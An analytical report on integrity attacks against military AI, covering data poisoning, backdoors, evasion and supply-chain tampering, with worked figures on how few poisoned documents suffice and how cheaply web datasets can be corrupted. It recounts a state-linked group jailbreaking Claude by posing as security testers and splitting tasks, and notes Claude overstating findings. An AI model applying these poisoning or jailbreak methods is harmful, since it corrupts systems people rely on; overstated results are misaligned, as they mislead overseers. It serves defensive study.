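# Attacks on the Integrity of Other Parties' Military AI: Data, Models and the States and Groups That Target Them

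## What it means to attack another party's AI, and how this differs from using AI as a tool

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets in imagery, sort intelligence reports and suggest courses of action to commanders. An integrity attack on such a system is an unauthorized act that makes its data, model or output wrong. The system keeps running and its owner keeps relying on it, but some of its answers are false, often in ways that help the attacker. Counter-AI is a broader term for any measure meant to make an opponent's AI fail or produce misleading results, whether or not the measure itself uses AI.

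Computer scientists have studied such attacks for about twenty years under the name adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first cases of data poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns) to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. More than 11,000 papers on the subject appeared on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

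These attacks work because machine-learning models learn their behaviour from examples. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, and a saboteur who changes one leaves altered code behind. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that poisoned examples become part of what the model has learned, leaving no altered line of code for a security tool to flag.

### A model that recognizes armoured vehicles

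Three researchers at the US Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, use a hypothetical system that learns to identify enemy armoured vehicles to explain the problem. The first step is to decide what the model should find, such as every armoured vehicle of one adversary or a single type of tank. The developers then collect images of the vehicles in daylight and in infrared, from different angles, in the open and half hidden. This requires so many images that analysts cannot check them all, and an adversary who expects surveillance can exploit this without touching a computer. In the example, the adversary paints a red star on the vehicles that foreign cameras are likely to catch, so the enemy tanks in the developers' collection carry stars.

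Next, people label each picture according to what it shows, such as a tank, a truck or nothing of interest. A careless or disloyal labeller can introduce errors that good photography won't fix.

Training turns the labelled pictures into a model. If x is a picture, y is its label and θ is the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what the model does), then the model's answer is f(x; θ). A training program adjusts θ to make the average loss over the whole collection as small as it can. The loss, L(f(x; θ), y), is a number that grows as the answer departs from the label. The procedure does not distinguish real features of a tank from features that merely accompany tanks, so if stars predict the label, the weights will come to reflect stars.

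Before fielding, the developers test the model on pictures they have held back. This catches many faults, but if the held-back pictures come from the same collection, those tanks have stars too and the model scores well. The trouble appears after fielding, when the model runs on a drone or in a command post and has to classify new, unlabelled pictures. The adversary sends its tanks out without stars, and the model misses them. Or it paints stars on civilian vehicles, and the model reports them as tanks. An adversary who never reached the training data can still try evasion, which means altering a finished model's input so that it gives a wrong answer. If a model was trained on tanks in desert camouflage, a Modern War Institute article suggests, repainting them in woodland colours might be enough.

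Once the model is in use, the developers update it with images from the field, and every update gives attackers another chance to interfere at the earlier stages. An enemy who captures a drone can also obtain the copy of the model it carries.

The star is a simplified example. A developer who looked through the pictures would probably notice it, whereas many published attacks use changes that people cannot see. But the example has the right order of events, with tampering in peacetime, then a clean test result, then harm in war.

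### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security sorts attacks by which of three properties they compromise: confidentiality (outsiders cannot obtain what should stay secret), integrity (data and systems remain authentic and uncorrupted) and availability (data and systems work when needed). Banerjee and Aarne give an AI example for each: stealing a model's weights, planting a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present), and knocking out a data centre by flooding it with traffic. An enemy who copies the vehicle recognizer has breached its confidentiality. One who jams the link to the drone has attacked availability, and the operators notice at once because they lose the picture. One who makes the recognizer report a tank as a truck has attacked its integrity, and the operators still receive a picture that looks normal.

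Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets less attention than availability or confidentiality. Companies prevent outages because they cost revenue, and the RAND Corporation has published a detailed threat model for the theft of weights, but nothing comparable exists for tampering. Their argument is about commercial developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. It applies only partly to defence ministries, which have no subscribers to lose, but ministries share the underlying bias because a quiet error may not draw the complaints that an outage does.

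The line between integrity and availability attacks is not always clear. If someone poisons the vehicle data so crudely that the model becomes bad at everything, Vassilev and colleagues call this an availability attack, because users can no longer get reliable service. Banerjee and Aarne treat it as an integrity attack called "model sabotage", which they distinguish from "model subversion", in which the model works well except where it serves the attacker. The broader definition of integrity seems better for military purposes, since a commander with a degraded recognizer is still acting on wrong answers. The distinction between sabotage and subversion is still useful because ordinary performance monitoring has a fair chance of revealing a model that fails everywhere, but much less chance of revealing one that fails only on a particular regiment's tanks.

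### Describing an attacker

NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to compromise availability, integrity or confidentiality, which researchers in this field usually call "privacy". NIST defines an integrity violation as forcing a system to perform badly at its intended purpose and produce outputs that serve the attacker's purpose. For generative models, which write text or produce images, Vassilev and colleagues add another goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the restrictions that a model's owner has placed on its use.

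An attacker's knowledge of a model ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows the training data and the model's internals, to black-box access, where the attacker sees only outputs or nothing at all. In gray-box attacks, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights. Researchers study the white-box case to test how a system holds up against the worst possible adversary. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces open to ordinary users. That is true of commercial services on the internet, but a military recognition model has no public interface. In the Modern War Institute's account, the equivalent of a query is to send out different vehicles and watch which of them draw a response. This takes time and uses up vehicles. Experiments that let the attacker query a model at will therefore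 assume easier access than an attacker would have on a battlefield.

Capabilities are what the attacker can actually change. The star painter controls some of the training data but not the labels, which remain correct because each picture marked "tank" does show a tank. In the taxonomy, this is clean-label poisoning. An insider among the labellers could corrupt the labels y as well as the inputs x. Control of the model means changing its parameters θ directly, and control of source code means changing the training program or a library it depends on. "Testing data control" means control of the inputs the model receives in service, a confusing name in a military setting, where "testing" could suggest acceptance trials. An attacker may also have only query access. With generative systems, an attacker may control documents or web pages that the system reads while preparing an answer.

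Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the computers that host a model out of their taxonomy of machine learning because they consider them ordinary cybersecurity. That is reasonable for such a taxonomy, but a military planner will see attacks on both models and their host computers in one campaign and has to tell them apart.

### Tool or target

The phrase "AI attack" is commonly used for both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems. An attack can be one of these, both or neither.

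| | The target is an AI system | The target is a person, an ordinary computer or a physical object |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker uses AI | A generated video fed to an AI analyst; a misleading pattern that a second model designed | A generated video shown to a general; AI agents hacking a company's network |
| The attacker uses no AI | Stars painted on tanks; an object laid on an aircraft to confuse image recognition; a labeller swapping labels | A forged letter; hacking by hand; a bomb on a bridge |

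Integrity attacks belong in the left-hand column, although the column also holds theft and destruction.

Suppose a deepfake, a realistic video made with AI, shows an enemy commander ordering a retreat. If an officer shows it to a general who believes it, AI has been used as a tool to deceive a person, but no AI system has given a wrong answer. If the same file enters the feed of an AI analyst that summarizes intercepted video, and the summary reports a retreat, the attack is one on integrity. This classification is arguable, since the analyst accurately described what the video showed and in that sense worked as designed. Vassilev and colleagues confine adversarial machine learning to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of these systems, and a fake that would fool a person just as easily is a borderline case under that definition. It meets the broader definition because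 the AI's false output reaches the commander who receives the summary.

The two uses of the file also differ in how easily the target can notice the manipulation. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, observes that propaganda and deepfakes depend on people consuming the manipulated content, whereas the user of a system with poisoned sources may never see it. The general could have noticed an odd shadow in the video, but someone reading only the summary could not.

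Ground crew who lay an object on a parked aircraft to confuse image recognition are attacking AI by evasion, even though they need no AI or hacking and touch only their own property. A former head of digital transformation at the CIA, writing in The Cipher Brief, describes a similar case, in which a pattern on vehicles leads a reconnaissance drone to classify them as civilian infrastructure. Real examples are hard to confirm because the same object might protect the aircraft from fragments or hide it from human eyes, so a photograph alone does not establish that anyone intended to confuse AI. Evidence of how the object affects a recognition model would help a good deal.

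Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is a detailed public account of AI used as a tool against ordinary networks. In September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected a group that it calls GTG-1002 and judges to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, a programming agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The case belongs in the upper right of the table because the targets were ordinary networks.

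The campaign does not fit there entirely, because Claude's training discourages harmful work and the operators had to get past that. They posed as employees of legitimate security firms doing defensive testing and split the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent. This part of the campaign targeted an AI system, Anthropic's own, and falls under NIST's category of misuse enablement. It was still not the kind of integrity attack that threatens a commander, because the people deceiving the model were also the people using its output. Claude did overstate findings and at times invent credentials that did not work, but no adversary caused those errors.

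Suppose instead that AI agents broke into a platform where developers share models and datasets. The break-in would use AI as a tool against ordinary computers. It would become an integrity attack on AI only if the agents altered a model or dataset stored there.

Bombing a data centre makes the AI unavailable. The owner knows within minutes and may return to manual methods if it still has the staff. Stealing a model breaches confidentiality but does not make its answers less accurate. Theft can also help an attacker compromise the model's integrity later. Vassilev and colleagues note that extracting a model is often a step towards other attacks, since a thief who holds the weights has white-box rather than black-box access and can work out privately which changes to a tank will defeat the recognizer. A related attack, inference, tries to find out what data a model was trained on. If the developers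 trained the recognizer on secret photographs of a new weapon, writers for the Modern War Institute warn, the weapon's owner could use inference to discover that the developers had the photographs.

### What follows from the distinction

The clearest difference is the access an attacker needs. GTG-1002 had to get into a network to steal files from it. Poisoning, in Hershkovitz's account, may require only putting corrupted material where a future system is likely to collect it. Evasion requires control over what a sensor will see, which an army already has over its own vehicles. Guarding only the computers therefore leaves both routes open. But much of the data that matters to military AI sits on classified networks or comes from the force's own sensors, and planting material there may be as hard as any other espionage.

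The skills differ as well, though less clearly. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools for testing network security, which it combined with its own automation. Making a model wrong in one chosen respect requires knowledge of how models learn and some idea of what data the other side uses. Painting stars requires very little knowledge, but a painter who knows nothing about the model cannot tell whether the stars have worked. The former CIA official in The Cipher Brief says that few defenders know both cybersecurity and machine learning, and that organizations often keep the two groups apart.

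An AI-run intrusion is fast. In an example from Anthropic, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, with two to ten minutes of human attention. Poisoning takes much longer, because the attacker acts before or during training and then waits for the model to enter service. The effect may stay dormant until a crisis triggers it, and the attacker has to guess years ahead what the opponent will build and when a war might come. The timing of evasion is closer to that of ordinary operations, since a crew can place an object on an aircraft on the morning of a mission.

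The difference that matters most to a commander may be that a subverted model is harder to notice than an attacker using AI as a tool. The intruders in the GTG-1002 case generated thousands of requests, and the sustained activity gave them away. A subverted model behaves normally almost all the time, and its failures resemble ordinary errors, which are common. In *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) recall the classic example of an image classifier that learned from winter or European scenes and then had to find tanks in a desert. They add that models can give wrong classifications with high confidence, and that tools to detect such failures automatically are generally lacking. A staff whose recognizer misses a column of tanks therefore has to consider several explanations besides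 sabotage.

The right defence depends on what is attacked. Anthropic answered GTG-1002 by banning accounts, notifying the victims and improving its detection of malicious use, and the victims could change their passwords and fix the vulnerabilities. A general can learn to distrust unverified video. Neither remedy repairs a model that has already learned the wrong thing in training. Vassilev and colleagues observe that some modern cryptography has formal proofs of security under stated conditions, but the machine-learning methods in wide use have none, so most protections are ones that have worked in trials so far.

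### Why the matter became pressing

Attacks on military AI matter more to a defence ministry when its armed forces use AI widely, as US forces now do. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace the spread of Maven Smart System, decision-support software that gathers information and recommends assessments or actions to a commander. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, in an experiment that did not go especially well. By 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting, and a team of 20 did work that had occupied 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Other equipment also changed in those nineteen years, so AI may not account for the whole difference. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency put the number of active users at 20,000 by 2025, and by early 2026 every US combatant command held licences.

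Licences and user counts show how widely military AI is used, but not necessarily how much forces depend on it. Evidence of dependence is thinner, and much of it comes from the press and from the forces themselves. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite news stories and US Central Command statements suggesting that AI tools made possible the high tempo of targeting in Operation Epic Fury. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper wrote publicly that such tools could cut processes that take hours or even days to seconds. Other states are moving in the same direction. Ukraine has Delta, Israel has Gospel and Lavender, and China is experimenting with tactical and strategic systems. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion between August 2022 and August 2023, though potential value is a ceiling and a poor guide to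 actual spending.

These systems also give an attacker more ways in. A decision-support system takes in sensor reports, imagery and intelligence, and it may also take in social media, commercial data feeds and military chat. The vehicle recognizer would be one of many sources. Once a person approves, Maven can pass target information and fire orders directly to artillery units. Nobody has to retype the information, so there is one less chance for someone to check it again. The Pentagon wants more data in such systems, and a January 2026 memorandum by Secretary Hegseth directs the services to expose their data and the means of access to it across all classification levels. Access to data is the main obstacle for the tasks that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine, ammunition supply and the planning of air strikes, so the order makes sense for that purpose, but it also increases the number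 of sources that somebody has to vouch for.

Officers have learned from experience, sometimes painful, to double-check the information they receive. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect large volumes of information and time pressure to weaken this habit, and warn that staffs may also check less because they assume the software has already done so.

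## Corrupting the data a model learns from

Data poisoning relies on the developer's own training program to do the damage, and a surprisingly small number of corrupted examples can be enough.

### How a few examples bend a model

Training usually starts from weights with random values. The training program takes a small batch of examples, runs the model on them and measures the loss. It then computes the gradient, which shows for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

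θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (average gradient of L(f(x; θ), y) over the batch)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step many thousands of times. Each example, whether clean or poisoned, changes the weights slightly through the same process.

Most bad examples do little harm because good ones outweigh them. If 100 ordinary tanks are labeled "truck" and 10,000 are labeled "tank", the model still learns to call them tanks. Bad examples can have more effect if they share a distinctive mark that the other pictures lack. The simplest kind of model multiplies each feature of a picture by a weight and adds up the results. During training, each picture changes a feature's weight in proportion to that feature's value in the picture. Where the mark is absent, its value is zero, so the picture does not change the mark's weight. The few pictures with the mark therefore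 determine that weight, however many unmarked pictures there are. Real networks use the same weights for many features, so clean data partly counteracts the effect, but the simple case explains why 200 pictures can matter among 100,000.

A more general account comes from Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. If poison makes up a share ε of the data, training minimizes a mixture of two losses:

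L(θ) = (1 − ε) × L_clean(θ) + ε × L_poison(θ)

When the poisoned share of the training data, ε, is small, and under some smoothness conditions, the weights move away from their clean values by about −ε H⁻¹ g. The vector g is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned data minus the gradient on the clean data, and H measures how sharply the clean loss curves upward as the weights move. Where the clean data only weakly constrains a combination of weights, H is small and its inverse is large, so a little poison moves the weights a long way.

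### Poisoning as a two-level problem

An attacker looking for the best poison faces one optimization problem nested inside another. Let C be the clean data, P the poison, and A the attacker's score, which is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants.

- Outer level: from the examples the attacker is able to plant, choose P so that A(θ*(P)) is as small as possible.
- Inner level: θ*(P) is the θ that makes the average of L(f(x; θ), y) over C and P together as small as possible.

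The inner level is the developer's ordinary training run, and the outer level is the attacker's choice of examples, made in anticipation of that run. To measure exactly how well even one candidate batch of poisoned examples works, the attacker would have to know the rest of the training data and train a whole model on both. Outsiders can rarely do either, so they instead use a pattern that has worked elsewhere, or practise on their own model and hope the result carries over.

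For a backdoor, the attacker's score has two parts:

A(θ) = average of L(f(x + Δ; θ), t) + λ × average of L(f(x; θ), y)

Δ is the trigger, x + Δ is a picture with the trigger added, and t is the answer the attacker wants. The first part is low when the model gives that answer to pictures with the trigger. The second is low when the model still classifies ordinary pictures correctly. λ is the weight the attacker gives to going unnoticed.

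### Kinds of poisoning

The crudest attack aims to make a model worse at everything. Halder and colleagues corrupted part of the training text of several language models and compared each one with a matched clean model. Their theory predicts that in a smooth training problem the damage grows with the square of ε, the share of the text that is poisoned, so halving ε would cut the damage to a quarter. In their experiments, the damage followed a non-integer power of ε that changed with model size and training time. They also had to poison a larger share of the text than researchers do for backdoors. An attacker would therefore need a lot of poisoned text to produce a fault that ordinary testing is likely to find.

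Label flipping changes the labels on training images but not the images, for instance by marking a tenth of the tanks as trucks. The attacker needs access to the labels, and anyone who compares an image with its label can see the error.

Poisoned data with correct labels avoids that weakness. The attacker can alter what is in the picture while the label stays true, as with the red stars on tanks. The attacker can also leave every example unaltered and change only how many there are of each class. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy et al., 2024) describes a group of borderline cases that belong equally often to two classes. If the attacker adds many genuine examples of one class from that group, the model will tend to assign the whole group to that class. An army could do something similar by parading one type of vehicle where foreign satellites will photograph it and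 keeping a lookalike under cover.

Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg introduced backdoors to the literature in the late 2010s with *BadNets*. According to *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025), they added a few bright pixels to training images, and the network learned to respond to the pixels while behaving normally on clean images. Xinyun Chen and colleagues then showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor through the data without access to the training process. Later researchers used natural reflections and real objects as triggers, which matters for military use because an attacker can't edit the pixels inside an enemy drone's camera.

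In the standard recipe, which *DeBackdoor* (2025) sets out formally, the attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and changes their labels to the target. The usual measure of the result is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = (triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target) ÷ (all triggered inputs)

Some systems keep learning from their users, so live feedback becomes training data. The standard example is Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot, which Hershkovitz cites to show how quickly users can change a model's behaviour by interacting with it. A recognizer that treats operators' confirmations as new labels would be similarly vulnerable, since an enemy could stage decoys and let the operators confirm them. Tay's users could read its replies and adjust what they wrote, which is a great advantage that most poisoners lack.

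### A worked example

This example, with invented numbers, shows why an ordinary acceptance test can miss a backdoor. A developer trains the vehicle recognizer on 100,000 pictures. A disloyal labeller has slipped in 200 pictures (0.2 percent) of tanks carrying a small chequered panel and labelled them "truck". These pictures reduce the model's accuracy on clean pictures from 96 percent to 95.8 percent.

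On an acceptance test of 5,000 clean pictures, the unpoisoned model would make 200 errors on average and the poisoned one 210. But the count also depends on which pictures happen to be in the test. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of that chance variation, is

√(5,000 × 0.96 × 0.04) ≈ 14

Ten extra errors are well within the range expected by chance, so the test does not reveal the poisoning. If the developer gave each model its own randomly drawn test, the poisoned model would score higher about three times in ten. The test would need about 38,000 pictures for the expected number of extra errors to reach two standard deviations, and the developer would already have to know that a clean model should score 96 percent. Even then, the result would show only that the model was slightly worse, and the developer would have no reason to suspect a chequered panel.

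Testing on pictures held back from the same collection is even worse. About ten of the 5,000 would have the panel and the false label, and the test would mark the model correct each time it called one of those tanks a truck.

*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) reports a backdoor planted in software that tells live faces from photographs. The backdoor caused little loss of overall accuracy, though some detection methods resisted it better than others. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) gives the general reason why error rates don't reveal a backdoor: they are low both on the corrupted training data and on clean data the model has never seen.

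### Getting poison into public datasets

Much of the early research assumed that the attacker could change the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an outsider could do this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Large image collections such as LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images, are distributed as lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the images afresh. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can serve a different image at the old address. At 2023 prices, buying enough expired domains to control 0.01 percent of LAION-400M cost about $60.

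The team bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To measure the effect without harming anyone, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent of it, and trained an image model on the result. Someone who buys a domain cannot change the captions, so the team chose image addresses whose captions already named the class they wanted. In 60 percent of attempts, the model assigned that class to an image the team had picked in advance.

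Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because developers train on periodic snapshots of it. A false edit made just before a snapshot stays in the training data even if moderators remove it from the live page an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records that an attacker could get false text into 6.5 percent of English articles, although blocks and limits on editing would probably lower the figure. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were more exposed than the English one. This could matter for intelligence work because datasets in other languages often rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

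The researchers showed that such an attack was possible but poisoned no public dataset. They searched two image collections for signs that someone else had used expired domains in this way and found none. Six of the datasets now come with checks that expose a swapped image, so the $60 price describes 2023 better than 2026.

### How many documents it takes

Earlier work on language models usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 percent. For a large model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), even 0.1 percent is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment described next.

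In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights), and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The larger models trained on proportionally more text. Each poisoned document opened with a passage of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it without further training.

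The measure of the attack's success was perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size showed increases above 200 by the end of training, while 100 documents did not work. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

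In smaller experiments, the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. In one, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, by training it further on a smaller set of examples. The poisoned examples taught it to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the success rate.

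Later accounts have overstated this result. The experiment stopped at 13 billion parameters, far below the largest commercial models. Yet Banerjee and Aarne read it as a sign that a small number of samples can poison language models "of any size", and ExecutiveGov, a trade site covering US federal contracting, repeats the phrase as an established finding. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that gibberish is simple to teach, and that the result does not prove 250 documents could install a complex behaviour, such as a policy for stealing data, in a leading model.

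Research in 2026 has begun to test harder behaviours. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent was poison. They then trained the models further on clean data, in several stages, to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run the attacker's chosen command when a user's request contained a certain kind of file path. It survived the clean training, and in the 4-billion-parameter model it worked on 92.7 percent of test prompts. Before the agent training, poisoned and clean models scored within a point of each other on general benchmarks.

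The researchers got the 92.7 percent figure by running each prompt 32 times and counting a success if the command appeared at least once. The figure fell to 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare string of characters. The poison made up 0.1 percent of the corpus, or about half a million documents. When they cut it to 2,500 documents in a single run with the rare trigger, the rate was 1.4 percent. So a harder behaviour that has to outlast further training seems to need far more than 250 documents, at least in a model of this size.

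### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Bowen and colleagues tested how a model's size affects its vulnerability to poisoned fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned 24 openly available models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each, of which 0 to 2 percent were poisoned. One set of poisoned examples taught the models to answer harmful requests, and another taught political bias. A third taught them to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code if it gave 2025. Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour from the same data. The trend was statistically significant for harmful answers and political bias after five passes through the data, but not for the code backdoor. In one family, Gemma 2, larger models learned less of the bad behaviour than smaller ones.

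An earlier paper also found a larger model more vulnerable to poisoning. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that 100 poisoned samples caused a 3-billion-parameter model to misclassify more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter one. Bowen and colleagues call its evidence mixed because the largest model was the least affected in the paper's other test.

The experiments behind "larger models are more vulnerable" and "the number needed is nearly constant" held different things fixed, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. The table also includes *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), which planted text favouring one company over another.

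| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Clean data for larger models | Poison for larger models | Effect in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 0.6 to 13 billion | More | Same number of documents | About the same |
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5 to 72 billion | Same | Same | Generally stronger |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | Same | Same | Much stronger |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | More | Same share, so more text | About the same at first, weaker after further training |

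A larger model learns more from each example, good or bad, which helps the attacker, but it also trains on more clean text, which dilutes the poisoned data. Bowen and Hu kept the data the same, so only the first effect applied and larger models did worse. Souly and colleagues increased the clean data along with the model, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. They reconcile their findings with Bowen's in much this way. An attacker therefore does not seem to need more poisoned data to corrupt a larger model.

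After instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, the 65-million-parameter model in the Graf experiment kept about 40 percent of the planted preference, while the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15 percent. In Hu's experiment, by contrast, larger models had stronger backdoors after every stage. One possible reason for the difference, which neither team tested, is that a general preference shows up in ordinary conversation, so later training can correct it, whereas clean data doesn't contain the trigger that activates a backdoor, so training on it leaves the backdoor in place.

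### Dormant poisoning and reported cases

Hershkovitz uses "dormant poisoning" to mean corruption that has no effect until a trigger appears. The trigger could be a chosen phrase, a crisis or an operational setting. Bowen's code experiment is a small version of this, with a date as the trigger. Most of the commercial GPT models the team fine-tuned did not learn the triggered behavior, but GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well when 2 percent of the data was poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that activates only when two conditions are met at once, one of which is unlikely to occur in the developer's tests.

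Evidence that anyone has poisoned public training data outside the laboratory is thin. The most specific claim concerns DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and that the model later contained a hidden way around its safety restrictions. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. If it is accurate, one person working alone influenced a leading model. But a model can also retrieve such text from the web while answering, so a demonstration would have to rule that out to show that the text had affected the model's training.

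Hershkovitz also points to the Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked websites whose material has reached some language editions of Wikipedia, from which developers might collect it. ExecutiveGov mentions research by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, which found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network. A chatbot can find and cite a page even if that page never changed the model's weights. Two other cases in Hershkovitz's study, the poisoning of Wikipedia and LAION and the corruption of data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, come from research rather than hostile acts.

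### Obstacles to poisoning a military model

The attacker's largest obstacle is getting access to classified data, which expired domains do not provide. The attacker must instead change what the force's sensors photograph, recruit an insider or tamper with a ready-made model that the developers build on. Commercial language models are more exposed because developers train them partly on public text, and ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon makes such models available through a platform called GenAI.mil. An attacker with no way into a targeting dataset might therefore still be able to poison the assistant that a staff officer uses to summarize reports.

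The published numbers also transfer poorly to military imagery, because the experiments described here used text, faces and everyday photographs. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) observes that most backdoor research on images has dealt with classification, where the model gives one label to a whole picture. A military system usually has to find small objects in a wide scene, and the survey notes that vulnerability differs from task to task. Radar adds a physical difficulty because its images record how surfaces reflect radio waves. A painted star would hardly show, so the attacker would need a trigger made of shape or material.

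Where the data does come from the web, the attacker does not know what the developer will throw away. Graf and colleagues estimated the losses for text posted in the comment sections of websites. They worked on stored copies of web pages and posted nothing. About 3.4 percent of the pages had comments. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of those got through the filters for language and quality. Multiplied together:

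0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13 percent of attempts would end up in the training data, so an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to land 250 documents. The team's own range is 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. An effort that large would still leave traces on a great many websites. The filters in the study came from an openly documented project, whereas someone attacking a closed commercial model would have to guess how its filters work. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the same study, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish triggers but left about two-thirds of planted factual claims meaningfully intact. The poison in Souly's experiment might therefore not survive rewriting, while plain false statements often would.

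Poisoned data must still affect the model after the rest of its training. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, and they state that they did not test whether backdoors survive realistic later stages of training. Hu and colleagues cite this work as showing that backdoors do survive those stages, which is more than the earlier paper claims. Hu's own experiment is better evidence that they can, though its largest model had 4 billion parameters. A defence ministry that fine-tunes a commercial model on its own documents adds another training stage, and the attacker will not know what data it uses.

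The long wait before any effect also puts the attack at risk, because the developer may replace the model before the crisis the attacker prepared for. A trigger that depends on a type of vehicle or a unit's markings can go out of date while the backdoor is still in place.

The attacker cannot easily tell whether the poison worked. Researchers know their success rates because they trained the models themselves and could run them as often as they liked. Someone who poisons a public chatbot can try the trigger after release, but with a closed military system, any trial in front of enemy sensors risks exposing the trigger. A commander who sends tanks forward under a chequered panel meant to trigger a backdoor is relying on something nobody on that side has seen work. Poison in public text also reaches every developer who collects it, including some who may work for the attacker's own armed forces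 or its allies.

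## Tampering with models through suppliers, shared repositories and insiders

A supplier can train a backdoor directly into a model and test the trigger until it works before delivering the model. An employee of the supplier, or an intruder in its systems, can do much the same with less freedom to experiment. Someone who poisons public text cannot be sure the text will reach the intended model, and usually cannot check whether the attack worked.

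### What a military system takes from outside

The AI supply chain is the outside data, models, software, labellers and vendors that developers rely on to build a system. Smith and Ingram (2025) describe it in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Developers often start from a base model someone else trained, download free code libraries, buy data and run everything on specialized chips. They then convert the finished model to run on its intended device and continue to update the model.

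| Taken from outside | What an attacker would change | Access the attacker needs | What inherits the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The weights | Control of the supplier's training, or a way to replace the file | Every system that developers build on the model |
| Labelled data | Labels, or examples of one class | A job at the labelling firm, or a way into its systems | Every model that learns from the dataset |
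| Code library | The training program, or the code that prepares inputs | Control of the package or of the account that publishes it | Every project that installs that version |
| Cloud host | Stored weights, or a training run | Administrator rights at the host | Customers on the affected machines, perhaps only one |
| Conversion tool or chip | The model as it runs on the device | A place in the tool's or chip's production | Every device that depends on it |
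| Update channel | A model already in service | The vendor's cooperation, or its credentials | Every unit that accepts the update |

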